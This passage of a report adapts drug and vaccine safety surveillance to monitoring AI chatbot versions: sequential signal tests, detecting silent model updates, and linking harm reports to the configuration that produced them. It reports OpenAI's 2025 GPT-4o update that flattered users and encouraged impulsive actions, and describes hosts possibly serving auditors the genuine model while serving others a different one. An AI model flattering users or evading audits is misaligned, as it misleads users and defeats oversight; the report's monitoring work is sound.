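If the observed count c is no larger than the expected count μ, the statistic is zero. The analyst declares a signal as soon as the statistic reaches a critical value, set so that the chance of a false alarm over the entire monitoring period is 5%. For monitoring that stops at 50 expected cases, Kulldorff and Silva calculated a critical value of 3.82. When the expected count reaches 10, 19 observed cases give a statistic of 3.20 and 20 give 3.86, so the analyst would declare a signal at 20 cases. A single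 test planned for that point would have needed only 16.

This stricter threshold reduces power. MaxSPRT needs about 50 expected cases to have 80% power against a rate ratio of 1.5, compared with about 30 for a single test at the end. But it can detect larger risks much earlier. The table shows Kulldorff and Silva's exact results for monitoring that ends after 10 or 50 expected cases. The last column converts their average time to signal into days, again assuming 100 background cases a year.

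| True rate ratio | Power, 10 expected cases | Power, 50 expected cases | Average days to a signal (50-case design) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 28% | 80% | 75 |
| 2 | 69% | over 99.9% | 33 |
| 3 | 99% | over 99.9% | 10 |
| 4 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 5 |
| 10 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 1 |

The averages cover only the monitoring periods that ended in a signal. These results are for a test that can signal after a single case. Requiring a minimum number of cases before a signal raises the power somewhat, and for small risks it can also shorten the wait for a signal. For a rate ratio of 1.5 and 10 expected cases, a minimum of six cases raises the power from 28% to 36%.

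The table also shows the effect of restarting the test whenever the model changes. A team that monitors one version through 50 expected cases has an 80% chance of detecting a rate ratio of 1.5. If the team instead restarts the test for each of five successive versions over the same period, each test has a 28% chance. At least one of the five tests will signal in about 81% of such series, but the chance of a false alarm rises from 5% to 23%. If the harm triples the background rate, restarting makes little difference to detection, because each short test has a 99% chance of finding it.

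A restart also discards evidence that had not yet reached the threshold. If five versions each have 15 cases where 10 were expected, the statistic for each version is 1.08, far below the critical value of 3.47 for a test of that length. Together they have 75 cases against 50 expected, and a statistic of 5.41, which is a clear signal.

There are also good reasons to restart, because data from earlier versions can hide a new version's harm. Suppose the earlier versions were harmless and had 40 cases when 40 were expected, and a new version then has 20 when 10 were expected. If the test uses only the new version's data, the statistic is 3.86 and the test signals. If it includes the earlier data, the total is 60 cases against 50 expected, the statistic is 0.94, and the test does not signal. So the right choice depends on whether the versions are likely to share the same risk.

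Influenza vaccines raise the same problem at a slower pace, because manufacturers often change the strains each year. According to *Enhanced passive safety surveillance of three marketed influenza vaccines*, the European Medicines Agency has required enhanced monitoring of every seasonal influenza vaccine since 2014, to find new problems before the busiest weeks of vaccination. A chatbot's new default model may have no similar period before heavy use unless the provider releases it to a small group first.

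### Signals that came within weeks

When many people use a product, signs of a rare harm can appear within weeks, as happened with the Janssen COVID-19 vaccine. The FDA authorised the vaccine on 27 February 2021. On 13 April, the FDA and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) recommended pausing its use while they investigated six reports of a rare blood clot in the brain combined with low platelets. *Joint CDC and FDA Statement on Johnson & Johnson COVID-19 Vaccine* (Schuchat and Marks, 2021) reports that more than 6.8 million doses had been given by then.

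*Updated Recommendations from the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices* (MacNeil, Su and colleagues, 2021) reported 15 confirmed cases of the wider clotting syndrome among about 7.98 million doses by 21 April. Thirteen were in women aged 18 to 49, a rate of 7.0 per million doses. By the rule of three, investigators needed about 430,000 doses in that group for a 95% chance of seeing at least one case, and the group had received roughly 1.9 million.

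Spontaneous reports from doctors prompted the pause, without a statistical test. The condition was so unusual that six reports were enough. It also appeared quickly, a median of eight days after vaccination, and all 15 patients went to hospital. Investigators knew how many doses people had received, and the vaccine did not change during those weeks.

Sequential tests can also give early signals, although much of the evidence comes from applying them to past data. *Active Surveillance for COVID-19 Vaccine Safety Using Sequential Analysis in Korea* (Jeong, Cho and colleagues, 2026) ran MaxSPRT month by month on the records of more than 43 million vaccinated people, using only the data that would have been available at the time. Vaccination began on 26 February 2021. The test signalled for anaphylaxis, a severe allergic reaction, nine weeks later, on 30 April, but not for myocarditis, inflammation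 of the heart muscle, until 30 September. Both signals came before the Korean authorities took action.

A large number of users can arguably make up for a model's short lifetime. A chatbot with 100 million users produces 300,000 user-years in little more than a day. At a background rate of 1 case per 100,000 people a year, its users would have 29 expected cases in 11 days, enough for a good chance of detecting a rate ratio of 1.5. Even if people reported only 1% of the cases of a rare harm, the first report would probably arrive in about 110 days. A provider could shorten the wait by searching its conversation logs.

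The argument works for harms that, like the Janssen clots, are severe, quick to appear, easy to recognise, and rare in people who have not used the product.

### What more users cannot fix

OpenAI did not publish GPT-4o's total person-time of use when it retired the model, so outsiders could not have calculated how many background cases to expect. Estimates can mislead, because an analyst who underestimates person-time by a third will find a rate ratio of 1.5 for a harmless version.

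Missing reports can hide a real harm. *SMS-Based Active Surveillance of Adverse Events following Immunization in Children* describes a project that prompted people to report side effects after vaccination. It recorded 32.3 febrile seizures (seizures caused by fever) per 100,000 doses of a combined measles, mumps, rubella and chickenpox vaccine, while the cohort studies and reviews it used for comparison mostly found between 58 and 96. Their age groups and follow-up periods differed, but the project probably missed many cases even with prompting. If reports cover only a third of cases and an analyst compares them with a complete background rate, a harm that triples the risk will appear to have no effect.

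Diagnoses in electronic records are also unreliable. In the 2014–2015 influenza season, Li and colleagues got a MaxSPRT signal for encephalitis (brain inflammation) from 17 recorded cases against 7.8 expected. When staff checked the medical charts, they confirmed only one of the 17 as a true new case. In October 2014, a signal for Bell's palsy, a facial paralysis, had appeared after 23,271 doses of another influenza vaccine, and only one of its five cases was confirmed. Checking charts takes time, and a model version could be replaced before investigators know whether a signal was real.

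Uncertainty about the background rate matters more as the number of users grows, because random variation in the number of cases shrinks relative to any error in the expected count. *Robust Alpha Spending for Unstable Data* points out that Poisson MaxSPRT treats the background rate as known without error. Suppose a condition affects 2 in 1,000 people a year and a harmless chatbot has ten million users. They will have about 1,640 cases in 30 days. If the analyst's background rate is 5% too low, the expected count will be about 80 too low, and even a single test at the end of the month will give a false signal about two times in three.

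Background rates can be wrong by more than this. The developers of the US vaccine monitoring system first tried sequential testing on older vaccines whose risks they thought they understood. *Vaccine Safety Surveillance Systems* reports that an older whooping cough vaccine appeared to cause fewer seizures than its newer replacement, the reverse of what earlier studies had suggested. The developers found strong trends over time in the recorded seizure rates, probably because the participating sites had become better at collecting data.

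A background rate taken from an earlier version of a product can also hide a harm that both versions cause. Li and colleagues calculated expected cases from people vaccinated in previous influenza seasons and found no signal for febrile seizures in young children in 2014–2015. They did find a signal when they compared a two-day risk period just after vaccination with a later seven-day period in the same children, with five cases in the first period and one in the second. They suggest that the historical rate may have been too high because it included two seasons in which the vaccine had itself raised the risk. Comparing a new chatbot model with its predecessor would similarly miss any harm that both models caused equally.

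Small additional risks are also harder to detect when the condition is common. The harm in the opening example added one case per 100,000 user-years and would probably be detected within 11 days among ten million users. If the same harm adds one case to a background of 200 per 100,000 user-years, the rate ratio is 1.005. By the formula above, the analyst would need about 248,000 expected cases, which would take more than 12 years to accumulate among ten million users. Throughout that time, an error of half a percent in the background rate would be as large as the effect.

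A false signal about a common condition can take weeks to rule out. In January 2023, the CDC announced that it was investigating a possible increase in strokes among people aged 65 and over after an updated COVID-19 vaccine. *Responses to Common Misconceptions Relating to COVID-19 Variant-Adapted mRNA Vaccines* reports that the signal faded over eight weeks and that no other monitoring system found one. Eight weeks is more than half of the estimated time that GPT-5 was the default model.

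An overall average can hide harm to a small vulnerable group. The reported rate of clots after the Janssen vaccine was 11.8 per million doses in women aged 30 to 39 and 0.9 per million in women aged 50 and over. MacNeil and colleagues found no reported cases in men after authorisation. Suppose a chatbot doubles the rate of the common condition above, but only in 1% of its ten million users. The rate ratio across all users would be 1.01. Detecting that increase would take about three years, or about two weeks if the analyst could identify the vulnerable 1% and count their cases separately.

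Separate counts can be slow to give a signal because small groups produce few reports. *Early signal detection of adverse events following influenza vaccination* looked back at reports of fever from the Australian state of Victoria. In 2010, reports on children under five would have given a signal by 21 March, a week before reports on all ages. But in most other years, the young children's reports took three to eight weeks longer to reach the minimum count, and in two years they never reached it.

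More users cannot shorten latency either. Ten million people who use a model for 11 days contribute as many user-years as 300,000 people who use it for a year, but a harm that takes a year of use to appear could show up only in the smaller group.

The table below applies these calculations to a version that is the default for 98 days, as GPT-5 probably was, and has ten million users, a number chosen only for illustration. Those users contribute about 2.7 million user-years. The table assumes complete reporting and a known background rate except where it gives a different figure.

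| Type of harm | Is 98 days enough? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Rapid and distinctive, 1 case per 100,000 user-years, almost no background | Yes | About 27 cases, the first probably within 11 days |
| The same harm, with 1% of cases reported | No | A 24% chance of receiving even one report |
| Triples a background rate of 1 per 100,000 a year | Yes | Weekly testing signals after about 10 days on average |
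| Raises the same background rate by half | Borderline | About 27 expected cases; a single test needs 30 and continuous testing needs 50 |
| Adds 1 case per 100,000 to a background of 200 per 100,000 a year | No | Needs more than 12 years and an almost perfect background rate |
| Doubles a background of 200 per 100,000 a year, but only in 1% of users | Only if analysts can identify the group | About two weeks if they count the group separately, three years if they don't |
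| Appears only after a year or more of use | No | Nobody has used the version for long enough |

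## Finding changes that were not announced

The estimate of what 98 days of monitoring GPT-5 could reveal assumed that the model stayed the same throughout. If an unannounced change on day 70 had tripled the rate of some harm, the average over all 98 days would be only 1.57 times the background rate. An analyst who didn't know about the change would have no reason to examine the last four weeks separately.

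A silent update is a change that materially affects a model's behaviour and that the provider has not publicly tied to a named version and date. Outsiders can look for them by checking what providers publish and by testing the models themselves.

### What can change under the same name

A provider can change the weights, system prompt, classifiers, router, tools or any other part of a configuration without giving it a new name. It can also keep the name while quantizing the weights, which means storing them at lower precision so that the model costs less to run, or while cutting the inference budget, which is the amount of computing the model may use on each answer.

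Some unannounced changes happen without the company's approval. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) lists three incidents in 2025 in which users of X received a version of the chatbot Grok with an altered system prompt. Grok's developer, xAI, blamed two of them on rogue employees and one on a bad update.

Other changes are public, but the model's name stays the same. OpenAI's *Changelog* reports that on 25 September 2026, three days after releasing GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, the company fixed a bug that had degraded their image understanding. It advised customers who use images to rerun their evaluations. The changelog also has five entries between 5 May and 7 October 2026 for "chat-latest", an alias for whichever model ChatGPT is using at the time. The entries are 23 to 62 days apart, and none gives an identifier for the snapshot behind the alias.

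### What providers disclose

In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) checked whether outsiders can tell which system a provider is serving. They scored nine companies on 29 questions about versions, changelogs, retirement, safety evaluations and outside testing. These companies offer their own models through an API, and they were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21. They also scored seven hosts, companies that run other developers' models, on four further questions.

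| What the provider makes public | Providers |
|---|---|
| Identifiers with a version or date | 9 of 9 |
| A changelog or release notes | 8 of 9 |
| Numerical safety results | 7 of 9 |
| Documentation of a fixed snapshot that customers can select | 5 of 9 |
| A list of the snapshots that aliases point to | 2 of 9 |
| Safety-relevant changes, marked as such in the changelog | 2 of 9 |
| The exact snapshot used in a safety evaluation | 1 of 9 |
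| The snapshot behind the company's chatbot | 0 of 7 |
| A way to match the model being served to its published evaluation | 0 of 9 |

OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, a long report on its safety tests, doesn't explain which snapshot produced its results. The card gives results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main", while the API offers a snapshot called "gpt-5-2025-08-07". Anthropic came closest to identifying the tested snapshot, since its card for Claude Opus 4.7 states that Anthropic tested the final released one. However, some of that card's results on dangerous capabilities are the highest scores from several internal snapshots, and outsiders can't confirm that the API serves the weights, system prompt and classifiers that Anthropic tested.

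DeepSeek's public release notes list ten releases under the name "deepseek-chat" over nineteen months, or about one every two months. The name has been available since May 2024, and it is the only version that Kefala and colleagues gave for their model. Because DeepSeek documented these releases, they were not silent updates, and someone who knows the date of a request can work out which release produced the response.

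Abraham and Bucknall's study is a preprint, and one person assigned all the scores. A co-author checked whether the evidence supported them, but did not score the providers independently. The study is also inconsistent about how many of the nine providers document behaviour changes in individual versions, giving four in the text and three in the code beside it. More importantly, the scores measure disclosure, so a provider with a low score might never change its models. Someone has to test the models to find out how often they change.

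### Comparing two sets of replies

A tester sends a fixed set of prompts to the model, saves the replies, and later sends the same prompts again with the same settings. Language models usually generate text partly at random, so two replies to one prompt can differ even if the model has not changed. The tester therefore collects several replies to each prompt both times and runs a two-sample test, which checks whether the old and new replies differ by more than chance would explain.

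Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, used 25 prompts that asked the model to continue a short passage from Wikipedia. They collected an average of ten replies per prompt, each up to 50 tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word). To measure how similar two replies to the same prompt are, the test counts the positions at which they have the same token. The test statistic is:

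D = (average similarity within the old batch) + (average similarity within the new batch) − 2 × (average similarity between the batches)

If the model has not changed, replies from different batches should be about as similar as replies from the same batch, so D should be close to zero. Suppose replies within each batch match at 12 positions on average, but replies from different batches match at only 9. Then D is 12 + 12 − (2 × 9) = 6.

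To find out whether 6 is unusually large, the tester can mix the two batches, split them at random many times and calculate D for each split. If only 3 of 1,000 splits give a D of 6 or more, the p-value is 0.003, and a tester who accepts a 5% false-alarm rate would conclude that there was a change.

With ten replies per prompt, the test had a median power of 77.4% for detecting several kinds of quantization and a watermark, which is a hidden pattern that lets a company recognise its model's text. It was much worse at detecting a switch from 32-bit to 16-bit weights. In a harder version that compared characters instead of tokens, the test always detected when one model was substituted for another, except between some closely related Llama models, where its power was about 75%.

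### One open model on many hosts

The same test can compare two companies that offer the same model. For a model with open weights, such as Meta's Llama, the tester can run the published weights and use the replies as the reference. In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues did this for four Llama models at 31 endpoints, the addresses to which customers send requests. The replies from 11 endpoints differed from those of Meta's weights, some by more than the replies of a different model would have. Each audit cost less than $1.

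The test cannot show why an endpoint differs. The host may have quantized the weights, added a watermark or made a mistake in its software. Of the seven hosts in Abraham and Bucknall's study, only Together AI disclosed the numerical precision of each model. Together AI served OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b in a 4-bit format called MXFP4, while Groq served the same weights at an undisclosed precision. Microsoft's Azure adds a default content filter that OpenAI's own API does not have, so Azure could block a message that the same model would answer through OpenAI's API.

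Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, found further differences among hosts at the end of 2025, including in speed, error handling and context length (how much text a model can take into account at once). They work for a company that routes requests between hosts, so they have a commercial interest in such differences. They did not compare the quality of the answers, but context length could still matter for safety. If a user mentions suicidal thoughts early in a long conversation, a host with a short limit might drop that message before the model writes its next reply.

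A host that recognises an audit could also use the genuine model for the auditor's prompts and a different one for everyone else's. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) presents a test that compares an API with a local copy of the model while avoiding query patterns that a host could detect. The test needs the original weights, so an outsider can't use it on a closed model such as GPT-5.

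### Cheaper tests for continuous monitoring

An audit that costs up to $1 is cheap to run once, but finding the date of a change requires repeating it often. Repetition also adds false alarms, as it does with weekly checks of harm reports. A test with a 5% false positive rate, run every hour, would give about 438 false alarms a year even if the model never changed.

Chauvin and colleagues reduced the cost by using log probabilities. Before a model chooses a token, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and some APIs return the logarithms of the highest ones. The method sends the prompt "x", asks for a single token, and compares the average log probabilities with earlier averages. Each request returns 5 to 20 numbers instead of one word, so a few requests provide a lot of information.

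In tests on small, deliberate changes to five open models, log-probability tracking had an AUC of 0.915 and model equality testing had 0.670. The AUC measures how well a method separates changed models from unchanged ones, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. At GPT-4.1 prices, hourly checks would cost $0.14 a year with log-probability tracking and $146 with model equality testing.

Chauvin and colleagues then checked 189 endpoints hourly for more than four months. To limit false alarms, they compared each set of 24 hourly replies with the set before it. They reported a change only if the difference was large in absolute terms and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. This strict rule could miss a change that a provider introduces gradually over several weeks.

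They found 37 suspected changes in a combined 42.8 years of monitoring, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. Of these, 34 affected open-weight models. None of the providers they contacted confirmed a change. Two declined to give details and two did not reply. They found no suspected changes on OpenAI's 19 endpoints in a combined 6.9 years, but by the rule of three, that is still compatible with a true rate of up to 0.43 detectable changes per endpoint per year.

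Only 23% of the endpoints that responded on OpenRouter returned log probabilities. For the others, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that needs only the text the model returns. At a temperature of zero, a model should always choose the token with the highest probability. But for some prompts, two tokens are almost exactly tied, and tiny variations in the computation decide which one appears. Even a small change to the model can break the tie, so that the same token appears every time.

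The tester finds these prompts by sending many very short ones three times each and keeping those that produce different answers. The tester then samples each chosen prompt 50 times for reference and three times at every later check. When two answers are equally likely, all three samples will match a quarter of the time even if nothing has changed, so the method uses five prompts. All five would give three identical answers by chance in only about one in 1,000 checks.

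| Method | What the tester needs | Accuracy (AUC) | Cost of hourly checks for a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model equality testing | Replies of up to 50 tokens | 0.67 | $146 |
| Log-probability tracking | Log probabilities for one token | 0.92 | $0.14 |
| Near-tied prompts | One token, at a temperature of zero | 0.90 | $2.20 |

The figures in the table come from two versions of a benchmark built by the developers of the newer methods, and each method's accuracy depends on its settings. In the 2026 comparison, model equality testing reached 0.88 at a temperature of zero and cost $67 a year.

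The researchers found at least one near-tied prompt on 78% of 131 relatively cheap commercial endpoints. In a separate trial, they monitored 53 endpoints once a day for 23 days and found lasting changes on eight. That is a rate of about 2.4 changes per endpoint per year, nearly three times the rate in the earlier study, although the two studies covered different endpoints. Together AI's changelog confirmed one of the eight changes, which happened on 29 January when the company redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different one with 14 billion.

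Providers can make both methods unusable, intentionally or not. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output from GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, which raises the cost of a one-token test. According to OpenAI's changelog, GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026 as the company's most capable model, does not return log probabilities or let customers set the temperature, so neither method would work on it as designed.

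A test that checks one token of the reply to a meaningless prompt, such as "x", can also miss important changes. If a provider loosened the classifier that screens messages about self-harm, the reply to "x" would probably stay the same. But a harmless change to the provider's computers could trigger an alarm.

### Checking whether a change matters for safety

After an alarm, a safety team has to find out whether the model now behaves differently in situations where people could be hurt. The team needs to run a second set of prompts that covers specific risks, such as self-harm, medical advice and delusions, and score each risk separately.

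A 2023 study shows how easily a tester can misread a change. Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared the March and June versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on several tasks. The share of GPT-4's programs that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%, and many people took this as proof that the model had become worse. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected that the study had confused behaviour with capability. The June version had started to put formatting marks around its code, which stopped the programs from running directly, but the study had not checked whether the code itself was correct.

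*Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) cites the fall as drift "without any version change". But Chen, Zaharia and Zou openly compared two different versions, as Chauvin and colleagues point out, so their result is not evidence of a silent update. The criticism still matters when interpreting such tests. A chatbot that stops giving a crisis line's number may have lost the information, or it may have started to ask a question first, and a score based only on whether the number appears would be the same in either case.

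Chishti and colleagues propose that businesses set a minimum score for each risk before they test an update, and hold back any update that falls short. They tried this on seven Claude models, running 25 programming prompts three to five times each. Results for database and login code stayed stable while results for structured data varied, which an overall average could have hidden. They also saw Claude Sonnet 4 write a database function that passed every test one day and failed one the next. They suspected an unannounced change, but with so few runs the difference could have been chance.

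Detecting a change in rare failures requires far more replies. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer to 2% of self-harm prompts and a change raises this to 4%. For an 80% chance of detecting the increase with a one-sided 5% test, a team needs about 900 replies from before the change and 900 from after it. It must collect the first 900 in advance, because the old configuration may be unavailable once the provider replaces it. A practical arrangement is to run a small test every hour and the larger safety test after each alarm, as well as on a fixed schedule to catch changes that the small test misses. Abraham and Bucknall propose requiring providers to disclose changes of certain kinds or sizes, or to repeat their evaluations after such changes.

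### Two faults that providers' own tests missed

Providers can see their own configurations, so they should find harmful changes sooner than outsiders. Two cases from 2025 show that providers can still miss such changes.

Over 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model sycophantic. It flattered users and agreed with them too readily, and OpenAI later acknowledged that it could validate doubts, fuel anger and encourage impulsive actions. The company explained that it had combined several changes to the model's training. One of them, a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, had probably weakened the signal that kept sycophancy in check.

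The update's results in OpenAI's standard tests had looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no release test for sycophancy and released the update anyway. Within days, users' complaints and OpenAI's own monitoring made the problem clear. OpenAI changed the system prompt on the night of 27 April and began restoring the previous version on 28 April, which took about a day. It also admitted that it had not proactively announced the update, because it expected the effect to be subtle.

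Statistical monitoring of harm reports would have been too slow to catch this fault. Among ten million users, there would normally be about one new case in four days of a condition that affects 1 in 100,000 people a year, so even a threefold increase would mean only three or four cases. A test for sycophancy could have caught it before release, because the fault appeared in ordinary conversations and did not take months to develop.

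Three separate faults in the systems that ran Anthropic's models degraded Claude's replies in August and early September 2025, although Anthropic had not intended to change the models. One fault sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for a different context length. It began on 5 August and affected about 0.8% of the model's requests until a routine change in how Anthropic distributed traffic increased the share, which peaked at 16% in one hour on 31 August. The other two faults disrupted how the models selected tokens, so some English answers contained stray Thai or Chinese characters.

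Anthropic investigated after users complained, and corrected the routing fault on 4 September, 30 days after it began. Its evaluations had missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Its privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations users were complaining about. The faults produced different symptoms on different platforms, which made the complaints look inconsistent. Anthropic responded by developing more sensitive evaluations and running them continuously on the systems that serve customers.

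Outside testing might not have found the routing fault any sooner. If Anthropic had misrouted 0.8% of requests at random, a check that collected three replies to each of five prompts would have had an 89% chance of missing the faulty servers. Users whose requests went to those servers would also have seen the usual model name.

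## Linking a harm report to the system that produced it

Suppose that on 3 November 2026 a man tells a safety team that he mixed two cleaning products after reading in an AI app's reply that this was safe, and that the fumes put him in hospital. He remembers the app's name and thinks he asked in mid-October. Before the team can count his report against a version, an investigator has to work out which configuration produced the reply.

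The man can't supply that information. Most of it is spread across the records of the companies between him and the model.

### What the user can't see

In this example, a small company runs the app. It sends users' questions to Anthropic's Claude models and shows the replies under its own brand, so the app's name does not reveal who developed the model. The company also writes the system prompt and can change it at any time. If it added a line on 20 October telling the model to warn about toxic fumes, a test in November would not show how the app behaved when the man used it.

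Memory makes the reply depend on the account. If the app had stored a note that the man was a chemist, the model might have left out a warning it would give other people. An investigator who asked the same question from a new account would not see that effect.

The company's records may also contain only an alias, or a name that could later become one. For example, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists "gpt-6-astra" as both the model's identifier and its default snapshot.

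People who use a developer's own app can usually see a model's name, but the app may switch models during a conversation. From March 2026, paying ChatGPT users who reached their limit for GPT-5.4 Thinking were switched to GPT-5.4 mini, which they could not select themselves, according to OpenAI's *Model release notes*. In October, the default was GPT-6.1 Terra for some subscribers and GPT-6.1 Sol for others, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*. A spoken conversation can also involve several models, because ChatGPT Voice can call on GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra for harder questions. Abraham and Bucknall found that none of the seven companies with chatbots disclosed the snapshot behind them, so even a correct name does not identify the exact version.

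Some model switches happen in the conversations that matter most for safety. In September 2025, OpenAI began testing a router that could send messages on sensitive and emotional topics to a different model. Willison (2025) quotes Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, as saying that the router switched models message by message and that ChatGPT would name the active model if asked. The Decoder reported that users were not told when a switch happened. Someone in distress was therefore more likely than other users to get a reply from a model they had not chosen, and probably would not have thought to ask which model it was.

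The model name shown to a user may be wrong. In the forum thread *5.6 pro model has been automatically downgraded* (2026), a ChatGPT user made the unverified claim that replies labelled "5.6 Sol" had come from a smaller model. Someone who appears to work for OpenAI replied that the company may temporarily limit access to some models because of activity on an account, but did not confirm that the labels were wrong. To check a complaint like this, an investigator would need the provider's record of which model ran.

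### How one router records a switch

Claude Fable 5 has safety classifiers that can decline a request. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* explains how an app can then get an answer from another Claude model:

1. The app sends the user's question and names the model it wants, such as "claude-fable-5". It also turns on fallback, either by listing up to three other models or by letting Anthropic choose one.
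2. If a classifier declines the request, it usually assigns a category, such as "cyber", "bio" or "general_harms".
3. Anthropic's system runs the request on the fallback model. When Anthropic makes the choice, it depends on the category, and for some categories there is no fallback and the refusal stands.
4. The response names the model that answered. It normally also contains a marker showing which model declined and why, and a list of every attempt.

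Suppose the log shows that the app requested Fable 5 for the man's question at 21:07 on 14 October, that a classifier declined the question under "general_harms", and that Claude Opus 4.8 wrote the reply. A team that sorted reports by the requested model would count this report against Fable 5.

Such a log is easy to misread. For about an hour after a switch, Anthropic's system can send later questions in that conversation straight to the fallback model. The replies have no marker, because no model declined the questions. If the app's developer had saved only the markers, the man's follow-up questions would seem to have gone to Fable 5. The model name in each response and the list of attempts would still be correct.

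Two models can also write one reply. If the app displays text while the model is writing, a classifier may stop Fable 5 partway through, and Opus 4.8 then continues from the unfinished text. By then the response has already identified Fable 5 as the model, so a log that saved only the first name would attribute Opus 4.8's text to Fable 5. If the app waits for the complete reply instead, Anthropic removes the unfinished text and Opus 4.8 answers without seeing it.

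Identical questions can also take different routes. If Opus 4.8 is overloaded, the user gets a refusal instead of an answer. Anthropic has kept revising Fable 5's safeguards since launch, so a classifier might block a question in October that it allowed in June, even though the app requested "claude-fable-5" both times.

Users of Anthropic's own app get more information. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains that when the app switches models, it shows a notice and labels the reply with the model that wrote it. The app keeps using the fallback model for the rest of the conversation unless the user switches back. WinBuzzer's *Anthropic Makes Claude Fable Guardrails Visible* (2026) reports that Anthropic made the notices for Fable visible in June 2026, so users may not have noticed earlier switches. The small company in the example would have to display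 such a notice itself.

A developer who buys Claude through another company's cloud service may have a different kind of record. *Fallbacks*, part of the manual for a testing tool from the UK's AI Security Institute, lists Amazon Bedrock among the services where automatic fallback does not work. On Bedrock, the developer's own software can resend a declined request to another model. AWS requires the retry to include a code from the refusal and be sent within five minutes to qualify for the credit that Anthropic offers. The two requests are separate, so the investigator would need the developer's log to see that they belonged to one question.

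### How often drug reports identify the batch

Drug regulators have a similar problem with biologics, which are medicines made from living cells or organisms. Batches of the same biologic can differ slightly, and some side effects have affected only one manufacturer's product or one batch. EU rules therefore call for reports on biologics to identify both the brand and the batch. An AI app's name is like the brand, and its configuration is like the batch.

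*The UK BIO-TRAC Study* (Klein, Hazell and colleagues, 2019) examined 6,108 electronic reports that patients and health professionals had sent to the UK's drug safety system between January 2009 and September 2017. Some reports named more than one biologic, so there were 6,219 entries. Only 38% of the entries had an identifiable brand name, and 15% had a batch number. In Dutch reports from 2009 to 2014, brand names were identifiable more often (76%), but batch numbers were even rarer (5%).

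The legal requirement took effect in the UK in 2012 but made little difference there. The share of entries with a batch number rose from 11% that year to 17% in 2013, and brand identification did not improve.

Many hospitals did not routinely record batch numbers. Klein and colleagues also surveyed 61 hospital pharmacists in England. At least 79% of those who answered said that their hospital routinely recorded the brand when it dispensed or gave a biologic, but only 38% to 58% said the same of the batch number. Many blamed a lack of electronic systems, and some considered it impractical to record every batch number by hand.

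Reports included batch numbers more often when recording them was already part of the work. Some biologics need preparation before a patient can take them, and manufacturing standards recommend noting the batch at that stage. For these products, 26% of reports included a batch number, compared with 8% for products that came ready to use. For AI, this suggests that software should save the model identifiers with every reply, since few users will write them down.

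The time between treatment and reaction mattered even more. When the reaction came within 24 hours, 54% of reports included a batch number, but when it came more than a year later, fewer than 3% did. These figures cover only the roughly one-quarter of reports with a known time to onset. If AI reports followed the same pattern, investigators could rarely identify the version behind a harm that developed slowly.

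An alias causes a problem that drug investigators also face with generic names. A biosimilar is a close copy of an existing biologic, and the two may have the same generic name. *EU pharmacovigilance regulatory requirements of anticancer biosimilar monoclonal antibodies* (Francescon, Fornasier and Baldo, 2018) points out that a report with only that name may not show which of the two the patient received. Finding the responsible product can be slow even when there are few candidates. *Biosimilars 101* reports that it was slow in an investigation involving just three anaemia drugs.

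### Reports on medical AI devices

The FDA's device database, MAUDE, already contains reports on AI products. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) covers 943 reports from 2010 to 2023 in a dataset of 823 devices that use machine learning. Fewer than five devices accounted for over 98% of reported events. One product type, a system that identifies microbes, had 319 reports, and a blood glucose monitor had 275.

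Many reports lacked basic facts about what had happened:

| Missing information | AI devices | All devices |
|---|---|---|
| Where the event happened | 943 reports (100%) | 90% |
| Whether the reporter was a health professional | 610 reports (65%) | 43% |
| Date of the event | 298 reports (32%) | 22% |
| Reporter's occupation | 283 reports (30%) | 13% |

The study's text gives 73% for missing information about whether the reporter was a health professional, but its own counts come to 65%.

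A missing event date is especially serious for software that changes. If a manufacturer replaced an algorithm on 1 March, an investigator could use event dates to sort the reports into those before and after the update. Almost a third of the reports on AI devices could not be sorted this way because they lack an event date.

Babic and colleagues want manufacturers to tell the FDA every quarter if they have significantly updated a device's training data or substantially changed the conditions in which people use it. The quarterly reports would also cover known changes in the patients using the device and checks on whether it treats similar patients alike. These proposals would give investigators a history of each product, but they do not add a field for the software version to individual harm reports. If a hospital installed an update three weeks late, investigators relying on the history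 would identify the wrong version for those weeks.

The reports also show that a complete record isn't enough to establish a cause. MAUDE classified two of the 943 events as deaths. The manufacturer later established that one death was unrelated to the device, and there was no indication that the device was involved in the other. In another case, a heart scan analysis missed a problem and the patient later needed urgent care. The manufacturer reported an injury, but its investigation found that a human analyst had made the mistake.

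### A minimum record for each report

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) recommends systems for reporting harms that happen after companies release AI models. If these reports identify a model only by the product's name, they will have the same gap as drug reports without batch numbers.

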